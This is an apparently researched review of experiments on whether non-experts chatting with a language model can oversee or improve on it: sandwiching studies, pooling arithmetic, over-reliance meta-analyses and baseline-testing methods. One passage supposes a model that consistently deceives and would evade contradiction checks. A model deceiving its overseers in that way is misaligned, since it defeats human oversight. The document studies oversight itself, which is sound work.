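The 18-point difference in planted flaws found is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, which suggests that people were not accepting critiques indiscriminately. But most of the faults they reported with assistance came directly from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The experiment therefore shows that people did better with the model's critiques than without them, but not that they improved on what the critiques would have caught on their own.

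A later OpenAI experiment did compare human-model teams with the model alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) called multiple-choice questions about short stories a "toy setting" and tested critiques of computer code instead. Contractors working with a model trained to find faults caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but they reported fewer nonexistent bugs because they rejected some of the model's false claims. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, so the result may not apply to non-experts.

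### What the view predicts

If conversation lets people correct the model, it should help most on questions that the model gets wrong when simply asked. People who only copied its answers would get all of those questions wrong. Questioning the model should also help people who know nothing about the subject, because the model supplies the missing information. People can score higher than they would alone just by copying the model, so only scoring higher than the model would confirm that they can correct it.

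Recchia and colleagues tested these predictions by teaching the reported strategies to 192 people. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Before talking to the model, participants got 55% right, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. After talking to the model, participants did not beat that score overall.

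The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and in 72 of them the participant still ended up with the right one. Copying the model's answer would have produced no correct answers in these cases, and tossing a coin would have produced about 96. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 40, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, combined information from different questions, or both. In another 20, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation without obviously contradicting itself, perhaps because of how the participant phrased the question or because its replies vary. The other 12 participants either learned nothing useful, seemed to enter the opposite of what they intended, already knew the answer, or used an outside source.

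The kind of questioning this view describes preceded a correct answer for about a fifth of the model's mistakes. Some of those 40 correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because a contradiction shows that the assistant is unreliable but doesn't always show which answer is right.

Later work automated this kind of questioning. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes and answers questions to check it, and then revises the draft. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to cross-check their own answers and decline to answer when the results were inconsistent. One version of the method reduced the share of trivia questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B answered wrongly from 22.0% to 9.7%, but the share it answered correctly also fell slightly, from 77.0% to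 74.3%. Cross-checking helped the model recognise doubtful answers but not find the right ones. A person who catches a contradiction in the same way still needs some basis for choosing another answer.

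## The view that participants pooled their knowledge with the model's

Participants in the 2022 experiment answered 57.2% of the MMLU questions correctly without help, so many had a basis for choosing a different answer from the model's. They could have beaten the model without detecting any of its mistakes, by using their own answers where they had them and the model's elsewhere. For example, a participant who knows some history but no law might overrule the model on a history question and copy its answer to every legal one. The combined answers would score higher than either set alone, even though the participant had not checked any of the legal answers.

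Recchia and colleagues proposed this explanation after reanalysing the transcripts of the 2022 conversations.

### Conversation length and accuracy

Bowman and colleagues had shared the full transcripts, along with those from a replication they had run with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues counted the messages participants sent before each answer and compared correct answers with wrong ones:

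| Average messages from the participant | Correct answers | Wrong answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original model | 4.52 | 5.60 | 0.013 |
| MMLU, stronger model | 3.61 | 5.80 | below 0.001 |
| QuALITY, original model | 4.53 | 4.54 | 0.97 |
| QuALITY, stronger model | 4.35 | 4.59 | 0.16 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if conversation length and accuracy were unrelated. On MMLU, participants sent about one more message before a wrong answer than before a correct one, and about two more in the replication. On QuALITY, the difference was close to zero with the original model and small enough to be due to chance with the stronger one.

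Each additional message on MMLU was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer (an odds ratio of 0.93). At that rate, if participants were right 80% of the time at some conversation length, they would be right about 74% of the time in conversations five messages longer. In the replication, the odds ratio was 0.85, which gives about 64% for the same comparison.

Recchia and colleagues also found that participants did best on MMLU when they sent no messages. They did worse when they reset the assistant at least once, and the same was true in the replication. This is some evidence against the view that conversation corrected the model, because participants had recommended resetting the assistant and asking again to catch its mistakes.

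The statistical evidence from the original experiment is weaker than its p-value suggests. The test treats the 399 answers as independent. If the four participants' answers moved together, the standard error would double, and the difference would shrink from about 2.5 standard errors to 1.3, which could easily be chance. The replication's difference would still be 2.4 standard errors. These analyses were also exploratory, so the researchers had not committed in advance to testing this pattern. The replication is therefore the main reason to believe it.

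One talkative participant who did badly could also produce this pattern, but Bowman and colleagues report that conversation length differed only modestly between participants.

A more serious problem is that hard questions may cause both long conversations and wrong answers. Suppose participants answer 40 easy questions immediately and get 38 right. On 60 hard questions, they would get 20 right alone and the model would get 30 right alone, but by questioning the model they get 37 right. They are right 95% of the time without a conversation and 62% of the time with one. The conversations produced seven more correct answers than copying the model would have, but comparing only those two percentages could suggest that talking to the model did harm.

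The transcripts could help separate these explanations. Four people answered each question, so researchers could hold difficulty constant by comparing longer and shorter conversations about the same question. The tests that Recchia and colleagues report instead combine all the questions, so they can't establish whether talking more caused participants to do worst where they talked most.

### The answer-or-defer rule

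Recchia and colleagues infer that MMLU participants may have followed a simple rule of answering a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. They suggest that this explains at least some of the gain. Under this rule, participants would send few or no messages about questions they knew and get most of them right. They would send more messages about the other questions, where their accuracy would depend on the model's.

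The transcripts fit the first half of this rule better than the second. Participants were right most often when they sent no messages, as one would expect if they already knew the answer. But deferring takes only one message, to paste in the question and ask for the answer. Participants sent four or five messages per question on average, so they were usually doing more than asking and copying. They may still have ended up accepting the model's first answer, in which case the rule would describe the result of the conversation but not how it went.

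The replication also fits the rule imperfectly. It used a more capable model, and the link between conversation length and errors was stronger. If participants deferred to the model on unfamiliar questions, a more capable model should have weakened that link by bringing their accuracy on those questions closer to their accuracy on familiar ones. Question difficulty may explain the result better. Participants may have settled most questions quickly with the more capable model and had long conversations only about the hardest ones.

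Participants' notes offer some support for the idea that they relied on their own knowledge. Bowman and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Bansal and colleagues that teams do worse when the AI system presents its answer before the person has tried the problem, and the 2022 participants' notes seemed consistent with this. Bowman and colleagues had also expected participants to contribute on MMLU, but by doing some of the reasoning. They thought the model would know more facts than the participants but would be poor at putting them together.

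### The gain the rule would produce

The rule can produce a gain over the model with no cross-examination at all. Let k be the share of questions that people answer from their own knowledge, a their accuracy on those questions, and m the model's accuracy on the same questions. Let r be the model's accuracy on the rest. People who follow the rule answer the first group themselves and copy the model on the second, so:

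assisted accuracy = k × a + (1 − k) × r

model-alone accuracy = k × m + (1 − k) × r

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

gain over the model = k × (a − m)

The team and the model give the same answers on the remaining questions, so the team's whole gain over the model comes from questions that people know and the model gets wrong.

The 2022 scores allow a rough check. Some of the unaided participants' correct answers on MMLU must have been lucky guesses. If they knew the answers to a share k of the questions and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, then:

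0.572 = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

This gives k = 0.43. Suppose they were right on every question they knew, so that a = 1, and that the model's zero-shot accuracy of 57.2% applied equally to questions they knew and questions they did not. The rule would then give an assisted accuracy of:

0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

The prediction is 75.6%, and participants scored 75.4%. In this calculation, they catch none of the model's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves, and they give about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, all copied from the model.

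Such close agreement is partly luck. With so few questions and participants, chance alone would typically separate the predicted and observed scores by about 3 to 5 points. The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- People either know an answer or guess blindly, with nothing in between.
- They can tell which answers they know, and those answers are always right.
- The model is no better on questions people know than on questions they don't.
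- When people defer, the answer they get in conversation is as accurate as the model's zero-shot answer.
- The separate sets of questions for the assisted and unaided conditions were equally difficult.

The first assumption probably makes k too high. Suppose people knew 30% of the answers and got 39% of the others right by ruling out some of the options. Their unaided accuracy would still be about 57%, but the rule would give only 70% with the model's help, which is five points too low. Something else would have to explain the difference. People may have combined partial knowledge with the model's, for example by ruling out two options themselves and asking the model for a fact that would decide between the other two. That would still be pooling, but it would take more judgment than either answering alone or deferring to the model.

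Some evidence from MMLU supports the second assumption. Unaided participants stated an average confidence of 54%, close to their actual accuracy, and Bowman and colleagues measured a calibration error of only 6 points. Participants therefore had a reasonable idea of when to rely on themselves, though they could still be wrong when they felt sure.

The third assumption matters more because a question that many people can answer is probably easier for the model too. If the model got 75% of the questions people knew right and 44% of the others, its overall accuracy would still be about 57%. But assisted accuracy would fall from 75.6% to 68%, and the gain over the model from 18 points to 11. Bowman and colleagues used different questions in the two conditions, so we can't tell from their scores how much people's knowledge overlapped with the model's.

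The fourth assumption may make the prediction too low. Participants could ask the assistant to reason in writing, as the best-of-20 model did. If the answers they got by deferring were right as often as that model's (65.6%), the rule would predict 80.4%, five points more than participants scored. These errors could cancel out, so the rule is best treated as showing that simple pooling could produce a gain of about the observed size.

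### QuALITY and the limits of the match

The same arithmetic fits QuALITY, where Recchia and colleagues do not think participants followed the rule. Unaided participants scored 48.6% on it, which gives k = 0.31 after correcting for guesses.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of questions people knew | 43% | 31% |
| Rule's prediction, using the zero-shot model | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Rule's prediction, using the best-of-20 model | 80.4% | 77.3% |
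| Actual score of individuals with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The actual QuALITY score falls between the two predictions. But Recchia and colleagues argue that participants' own knowledge would have been of little use in answering the questions, because they had no time to read the story. The researchers think this is probably why conversation length was unrelated to accuracy on this task.

Unaided participants earned their QuALITY score largely by searching the story for five minutes. Participants with the assistant spent some of that time talking to it, so they can't have combined everything they would have found alone with everything the model got right. Unaided participants also had a poorer sense of what they knew. Their average stated confidence was 38%, about 10 points below their accuracy, and their calibration error was 17 points. People who underestimated themselves this much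 would have had trouble deciding when to defer to the model.

The formula can predict the score correctly on a task where people probably weren't following the rule, so its success on MMLU is weak evidence that they followed it there.

The two tasks differ more clearly in the group votes. If four people all defer to the same model, they will tend to copy the same mistakes, and combining their answers will help little. With the model's help, voting added 2.6 points to the individual average on MMLU and 9.2 on QuALITY. If each group of four is treated as one person who knows some answers and defers to the model on the rest, the formula gives 81 to 84% on MMLU and 73 to 78% on QuALITY. The votes scored 78.0% on MMLU and 86.0% on QuALITY. The QuALITY vote was at least 8 points above the prediction, a difference of two to three standard errors.

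This suggests that QuALITY participants found different evidence in the conversation and the story, and that the vote combined their findings. The result is harder to explain if they were mainly copying the assistant. The MMLU result is compatible with copying, but hard questions can also lead people to the same mistakes for other reasons. The assistant's replies also varied between conversations, so even people who always deferred to it would not have copied identical answers.

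The main difficulty for the view that pooling fully explains the 2022 result is the gain on QuALITY. Individuals beat the best-of-20 model by about as much on QuALITY as on MMLU. If pooling explains the MMLU gain, something else has to explain the QuALITY gain, and it may be that participants checked the assistant's quotations against the story. Some checking may also have contributed to the gain on MMLU.

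### How the views could be separated

If the pooling view is right, people who know more should add more to the model's score. The crowd workers that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MMLU scored 34.5%, which gives k = 0.13 after correcting for guesses. If they had followed the rule with the 2022 model, their gain over its zero-shot score would have been about 5 points, not 18. The participant whom Bowman and colleagues excluded from MMLU scored 84% unaided, which gives k = 0.79 and a predicted gain of about 34 points. If most of the gain came from questioning the model, it should depend much less on what people already knew.

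Researchers could test this view directly by recording each person's answer before they talk to the model, then counting how often people corrected the model on questions they had first answered correctly and on questions they had first got wrong. Only corrections on the second group of questions would show that people had learned something from the conversation. Recchia and colleagues recorded first answers in their own experiment and chose specialised questions so that participants would already know as little as possible. Overall, the participants were no more accurate than the model.

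That result fits the pooling view, but it doesn't prove that pooling produced the gain in 2022, because the participants, questions and model were all different.

Pooled answers still have some value for a developer who wants better training data, because people do remove some of the model's mistakes. But they remove mistakes only on questions they could have answered without the model. Recchia and colleagues point out that a team can beat both of its members this way without anyone assessing the model's arguments or recognising when it is likely to be wrong. Overseeing a more capable system would depend on those abilities, because people could answer few questions better than the system by themselves.

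### What happens as models improve

Recchia and colleagues argue that the rule stops providing meaningful oversight as models become more capable. The formula shows how quickly this could happen. The figures below keep k at 0.43, the estimate for the 2022 participants, and show the gain over the model in percentage points:

| Model's accuracy on questions people know | Gain if people are right on all of them | Gain if people are right on 95% of them |
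|---|---|---|
| 57.2% | 18.4 | 16.2 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 97% | 1.3 | −0.9 |

The people in this table know as much in the last row as in the first, but the model makes fewer mistakes for them to correct. Once the model is more accurate than people on the questions they think they know, they would do better to defer to it every time.

Models passed 90% some time ago on successors to MMLU. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions in 14 subjects and gives up to ten options instead of four. In Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score as of 1 September, 92.38%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 91.59%. The models were given five solved examples and wrote out their reasoning before answering. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores had become too high to distinguish between models.

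Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 93.2% on a shorter, multilingual version of MMLU. Both leading scores are above the 90% estimated for experts on the original MMLU. The tests differ, so these scores don't show by how much today's models would beat experts on the 2022 questions, but they suggest MMLU is now unsuitable for sandwiching.

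With k = 0.43 and a model that gets 92.38% of the known questions right, the largest possible gain is 3.3 points. Participants could reach it only if they were right every time they overruled the model. The 2022 value of k is also probably too high for MMLU-Pro, because ordinary participants would know fewer of the answers to its harder questions with more options.

The model makes more mistakes on harder questions, but pooling would still add little. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when an older model answered the questions it refused. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, it scored 53%, even though it refused 9% of the questions. That leaves many wrong answers, but a non-expert could correct few of them from memory. If non-experts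 knew 2 answers in 100 and the model already had half of those right, pooling would add one percentage point.

Pooling can last longer where people have information that no model could have learned in training, such as a patient's knowledge of their own symptoms. People have no such advantage on exam questions, and those who overrule a strong model without good reason will lower its score.

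## The view that non-experts lower a strong model's accuracy

Overruling a model improves its score only if the person can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. A third reading of the 2022 result is that most non-experts can't do this well enough, so once a model is clearly better than they are, their changes introduce more errors than they correct. On this reading, the 2022 participants scored higher than their model because it was weak or because they had an advantage that people usually lack.

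The formula for gain over the model shows where help turns into harm. If M is the model's accuracy alone, f the share of its wrong answers that people fix and s the share of its right answers that they spoil, people improve on the model only if:

f / s > M / (1 − M)

To improve on a model that is right 60% of the time, people must correct its wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they change its right answers to wrong ones. That ratio must exceed 3 at 75% accuracy and 9 at 90%.

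A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never score below the model, because they could always defer to it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) starts from that ideal and analyzes what happens when people treat an AI system's evidence as independent of their own, although the two overlap. People who do this count the shared evidence twice, and when the overlap is large, a more capable AI system can make the team of person and AI less accurate. In this analysis, OpenAI's GPT-4o falls in the region where the AI alone is more accurate than the team. A weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, is on the border of the region where the team does best. Non-experts are probably prone to this mistake on exam questions, since whatever they half remember about a subject is likely to be in the model's training text too.

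### Recchia and colleagues' first experiment

Recchia and colleagues tried to replicate the 2022 result on questions where people would have little knowledge to add to the model's. They preregistered the prediction that people talking to a model would outperform the model alone.

The 192 participants came from the UK through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each answered four questions on medicine, Lojban and two branches of law, drawn from a pool of 48 per subject. The law and medical questions came from specialist books, and the researchers removed all but one of the wrong options. For Lojban, participants chose between a valid sentence and a scrambled version of it.

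The assistant was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI chat model. The researchers first recorded its answer to every question when asked directly. They chose the pool so that the model was right on exactly 36 of the 48 questions in each subject, and on three of each participant's four questions, which fixed the model's accuracy on its own at 75%.

A tutorial taught everyone the strategies that the 2022 participants had recommended and warned that the assistant was usually right but sometimes made things up. Participants could not use a search engine. They stated a probability for each option before and after the conversation.

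The researchers had half the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each option, before they began to chat. They also told half the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if the model became at least 10 points more accurate when it imitated their way of questioning.

| | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, unaided | 55% | 51–58% |
| Participants with the model | 71% | 68–74% |
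| – without arguments for both options | 69% | 65–73% |
| – with arguments for both options | 73% | 69–77% |
| Model alone | 75% | fixed by design |

Talking to the model raised people's accuracy by 16 points, but copying its direct answers would have raised it by 20. The 4-point shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The result also contradicted the researchers' prediction, so it is harder to attribute to wishful analysis.

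People who saw no arguments were significantly less accurate than the model (p = 0.003), while those who saw arguments for both options were not (p = 0.37). However, the arguments did not significantly raise overall accuracy (p = 0.43), so these results don't show that they closed the gap. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference either.

One scoring rule may have made the shortfall look larger. Recchia and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the participant gave the right option more than 50%, so even splits earned no credit. In a later experiment, they gave even splits half credit. If about 60 of the 768 final answers were even splits, half credit would have raised participants' accuracy only to the model's level.

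### Answers fixed and answers spoiled

The published figures are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened to the model's answers. The 192 participants gave 768 answers, and about 545 were correct. The model's direct answer had been wrong in 72 of those cases and right in about 473.

| Model's direct answer | Cases | Participant finished right | Participant finished wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 473 | about 103 |
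| Wrong | 192 | 72 | 120 |

Participants corrected 37.5% of the model's wrong answers but changed about 18% of its right answers to wrong ones. The first rate was 2.1 times the second, and it had to be more than 3 times the second for participants to improve on the model's accuracy. At the same rates, they would have lowered the score of a model that was right 90% of the time by about 12 percentage points.

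Pooling people's knowledge with the model's can't explain why accuracy fell so much. Unaided accuracy of 55% on two-option questions suggests that people knew about 10% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others, they would have scored about 77%. Recchia and colleagues think it plausible that participants seldom followed this rule or applied it badly. Short conversations were not associated with higher accuracy, although they had been on MMLU in 2022.

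The problem may have been that participants overestimated their own knowledge. On questions where they reported being more than "just guessing" before the conversation, they were right only 60% of the time. Unless the model did unusually badly on those questions, participants who trusted a hunch over its answer would usually have done better to accept the answer.

Their stated probabilities show that the conversations did carry some information. The researchers measured changes of belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

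log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.10 and 90% has 2.20. The same change in probability is a larger change in log-odds near certainty, so moving from 90% to 95% raises the log-odds more than moving from 50% to 55%.

Participants' belief in the model's direct answer rose on average by 1.51 in log-odds when the answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. For someone who began at 50%, these shifts would lead to about 82% and 69%. Participants therefore had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but talking to the model still made them more confident in its wrong answers.

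Someone with no other evidence who learns the answer of a model that is right 75% of the time should shift toward that answer by 1.10 in log-odds. Participants shifted by 1.33 on average across all questions, although they had been told only that the model was usually right. Those who saw arguments for both options shifted by 1.07, and the others by 1.60. In an exploratory analysis, the group that saw arguments was also more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong.

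### The 72 corrected answers

Contradictions or combined information preceded 40 of the 72 corrected answers, but in 20 others the model's replies supported the right option during the conversation. This complicates the comparison with the model alone, because the researchers had determined its answers before the experiment, while its replies varied with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next. They probably also supported the wrong option at times on questions that the model had first got right. Some of the roughly 103 spoiled answers may therefore have come from people who deferred to a model that had changed its answer, rather than from people who overruled good advice. A developer would still have got more accurate answers by asking the model once and keeping its answer.

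Recchia and colleagues also doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a better model. A model that consistently held a false belief, or that tried to deceive, would produce few contradictions.

### Trying to make the model imitate participants

If some participants had found a good way of questioning the model, the researchers might be able to automate it and produce better answers for training. To test this, they showed GPT-3.5 a conversation from one participant and asked it to write a new one in the same style, playing both the questioner and the assistant, until it reached an answer. They repeated this for every participant on 72 new questions, of which the model got 75% right when asked directly. The sample conversation always came from the same subject as the new question, to give the strategy the best chance of working.

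No participant's conversations raised accuracy by the 10 points needed for the bonus. The best result, 84.9%, fell just short of the target and came from someone who had held particularly long conversations. The researchers thought this person's style mainly gave the model more room to reason before it answered, much as chain-of-thought prompting does. The best of 192 attempts would also look good partly by luck.

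The failure is weaker evidence about the participants than their own scores are. GPT-3.5 may have been bad at imitating them, and noticing something odd in a reply takes judgment that one sample conversation may not convey.

### How the design differed from the 2022 experiment

Bowman et al. and Recchia et al. both had non-experts chat freely with a language model about multiple-choice questions, but the experiments differed in most other ways.

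| | 2022, MMLU | 2022, QuALITY | Recchia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options per question | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Participants in the results | 4 | 4 | 192 |
| Questions per person with the model | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Unaided accuracy | 57.2% | 48.6% | 55% |
| Estimated share of answers known | 43% | 31% | 10% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% | 75% |
| Correct answer shown after each question | Yes | Yes | No |
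| Time per question | No limit | 5 minutes | No limit, median about 7 minutes |
| Pay | At least $20 an hour | At least $20 an hour | £18.16 for about an hour, possible £6 bonus |
| Source to check claims against | None | The story | None |
| Model | Anthropic, 52 billion parameters | Anthropic, 52 billion parameters | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 |

The two-option format should have helped Recchia and colleagues' participants. With two options, anyone who correctly rejects the model's answer has found the right one, but with four, three remain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who rejected an AI system's wrong suggestion chose the right answer only 28.9% of the time. The number of options therefore can't easily explain why the 2022 participants did better.

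Participants' prior knowledge and the strength of the model probably explain much of the difference from the MMLU results. In the 2022 MMLU experiment, unaided participants were on average as accurate as the model was when asked directly. Recchia and colleagues' participants scored 20 points below the model in their study, and knew few answers that could make up for their mistakes.

Applying these participants' rates of fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones to the 2022 model gives an estimate of how much the model's strength mattered. Participants who fixed 37.5% of that model's wrong MMLU answers and spoiled 18% of its right ones would have beaten its direct answers by about 6 points and its best-of-20 score by about 1. A weaker model would therefore have been enough to turn the loss into a small gain. But the 2022 participants beat those two scores by 18 and 10 points, so they must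 also have fixed a larger share of wrong answers, spoiled a smaller share of right ones, or both. The estimate is also generous, because wrong answers are harder to fix when there are four options.

The QuALITY results are harder to explain this way. The best-of-20 model scored 18 points higher than unaided participants, nearly the same gap as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, yet people working with the assistant scored almost 10 points higher than the model. They had the story on the screen and could check what the assistant told them. Recchia and colleagues list the lack of any outside source among the limits of their experiment, and this is probably the most important difference between the two tasks.

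Feedback could matter too, because seeing the correct answers may have taught the 2022 participants when to trust the assistant. Recchia and colleagues' participants were not shown the answers. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back to the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had reviewed in 2024 and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. Teams averaged 0.12 standard deviations above the stronger of the person and the AI system with feedback and 0.17 below without it, though the evidence for this difference was only tentative.

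The difference between teams with and without feedback was larger when the AI system explained its output, as a chat model can. Teams with both explanations and feedback averaged 0.30 above the stronger party, while those with explanations alone averaged 0.31 below. The 0.30 average comes from only 24 results, and no study in the set varied feedback alone, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. The 2022 participants' own scores also showed little sign of learning.

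A lack of time is a weaker explanation. Recchia and colleagues suggest that seven minutes may have been too little, but they told participants they could spend more than ten, and the QuALITY participants did well with five.

Hourly pay was similar in the two experiments, but participants' effort may have differed. The few 2022 participants all made a serious effort, while Recchia and colleagues note that people recruited through sites like Prolific vary in effort. The bonus had no effect, but this is only weak evidence against a difference in effort, because the bonus depended on how well the model could imitate a participant and did not directly reward correct answers.

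The models differed in more than accuracy. GPT-3.5's mistakes may have been more convincing or more consistent than those of Anthropic's assistant, though neither experiment can show this. Because so many features changed at once, the reversal could have several causes, and measuring how much each contributed would require an experiment that varied them separately.

### The meta-analysis of human-AI teams

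The wider literature supports the claim that people tend to drag down a stronger system. The average shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) combines two opposite results:

| Stronger party when working alone | Effect sizes | Team compared with the stronger party | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
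| Human | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI system. People who are worse at it have less knowledge to draw on when they decide whether to overrule the system, so their interventions lower accuracy. Recchia and colleagues' participants seem to have had the same problem with their hunches.

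The newer studies showed no average shortfall. Effects published in 2020 and 2021 averaged −0.56 and −0.47, but those from 2022 averaged 0.01 and those from the first half of 2023 averaged 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a possible sign of progress, perhaps because researchers had begun designing experiments that bring out the strengths of both people and AI.

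Alternatively, the mix of studies may have changed. On average, teams fell short of the AI alone by 0.21 in the 2020 studies and beat it by 0.82 in the 2022 studies. Teams usually beat the AI by a wide margin when the human is stronger, so the later studies may have included more AI systems weaker than their users. If so, the yearly averages would be weak evidence about what happens when the model is stronger.

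Few of these experiments resemble a conversation with a language model. Most research at the time still used systems built for a single task, such as classifying images or predicting prices. Of the 370 effect sizes, 107 came from simple statistical models and 65 from experiments in which the researchers only pretended to have an AI system. The other 198 came from deep learning, the family of methods that includes language models, and averaged close to zero (−0.02).

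The collaboration also took a different form. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The person might see a predicted label with a confidence score or an explanation, but generally could not ask follow-up questions. Vaccaro and colleagues also required every study to report the accuracy of the AI alone, and note that early research on generative AI often did not report it.

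The 2024 average is therefore a poor guide to chat experiments. The 2026 update is a better guide because it includes only generative AI, and it still found a shortfall of 0.35, so the problem was not limited to older systems. In the update, Vaccaro and colleagues also found that crowd workers improved less with AI help than other participants did, which fits the suspicion that Prolific participants were at a disadvantage. That analysis was exploratory, and crowd workers may have been given different tasks.

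### Where weaker people still improve on the AI

People sometimes lower a model's accuracy by far more than 4 points. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect lies with the help of a model that was right 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. People are known to be poor at detecting lies, so participants had little basis for overruling the model. They still overruled it when given information about its accuracy and confidence.

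People working with a stronger AI system do not always lower its accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which people reviewed default judgments, which courts make against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every legal requirement they checked, but reviewers working with the assistant generally did better than either alone. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of the errors.

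Question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did even better relative to unaided participants, getting 81.7% of answers right compared with slightly more than a third. Picking the best AI on the team for each question would have given about 75%. Participants rarely supplied their own answers, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses. They contributed mostly by choosing between the AI systems' answers, which may take less knowledge than rejecting a single AI answer and working out the right one.

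## How testing the model alone changes the verdict

Any claim that a human-model team beat the model depends on the model's score when working alone, which can change by tens of points with the prompt. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, tested GPT-4o on 95 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU. It got 49% right when it had to reply with a single letter and 85% when it could reply in free text. People who chatted with GPT-4o about the same questions scored between 70% and 73%, which is more than 20 points above the model's single-letter score but at least 12 points below its free-text score.

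### Four ways to test a model alone

Letter-only testing requires the model to answer with a single letter. This makes marking easy, and public leaderboards such as HELM use it, but the model has to choose before it can write out any working. In one question from the study, someone draws two marbles from a bag of 4 red and 6 blue without putting the first one back. The model has to pick the probability that both are the same colour, which is (4 × 3 + 6 × 5) / (10 × 9), or 7/15, without writing out the calculation.

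For few-shot testing, Chang and colleagues added five solved questions, each followed only by its correct letter. These examples showed the answer format but still left the model no room to work through a problem. They changed GPT-4o's mathematics scores by no more than two points but raised its score on questions about moral scenarios from 71% to 80%.

Reasoning prompts are meant to make the model work through the problem before answering. Bowman and colleagues used one, "Let's think step by step", for their best-of-20 score.

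Free-text testing comes closest to a user pasting a question into a chatbot. Chang and colleagues gave the model the question and its four options with no instructions. They then had GPT-4o extract the final answer from the reply, if there was one, without showing it the correct answer. They asked each model each question 50 times under each method, using the same randomness setting as in the chats with people.

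Free-text scores depend heavily on how the marking software extracts answers from a model's replies. *Learning to Look* (2026) describes a model that scored 8.9% on MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images, largely because the software could not find the answers in its long replies. Better extraction rules raised the score to 55.1% for the same replies.

All of these methods normally show the model the answer options, which can help it even when it doesn't know the answer. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) cites experiments in which models scored well above chance when shown only the options. A person who asks the model the question without the options removes that help.

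### An early comparison with letter-only scores

The crowd workers in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* usually beat the models they were using, but according to Chang and colleagues, the models tested alone had to answer with only the letter of their choice. Each worker answered ten questions from a pool of 30, which had six from each of five MMLU subjects: global facts, nutrition, US foreign policy, college chemistry and miscellaneous. Three of the four models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, and the fourth was AI21 Labs' Jumbo.

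| Model | Accuracy of workers with the model | Queries per question |
|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 1.78 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 2.32 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 2.57 |
| Davinci | 48% | 2.66 |

The standard errors on the accuracy figures are between 2 and 3 points. Workers reached the highest accuracy with the fewest queries when they used TextDavinci, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

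A model's score alone was a poor guide to how useful it was to workers. On nutrition, TextBabbage scored lowest alone but tied with TextDavinci for the best score with workers. On US foreign policy, Jumbo scored lowest alone and Davinci highest, yet workers did better with Jumbo. The researchers suggest that people may have used the models to find relevant information instead of asking them for the answer, and a letter-only test doesn't measure that. But each question is worth 17 points of a model's score in a subject, so some of these reversals may be chance.

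The published comparison has no free-text scores, so it can't show whether the workers would still have led on a more demanding test. Chang and colleagues built on this experiment with 396 questions, newer models and a free-text baseline.

### The ChatBench experiment

For the main study, Chang and colleagues recruited 650 people in the US through Prolific. They paid each person $5 for a task of about 25 minutes, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Participants weren't told which model they had. They had to send at least one message per question but could otherwise use the chatbot as they wished.

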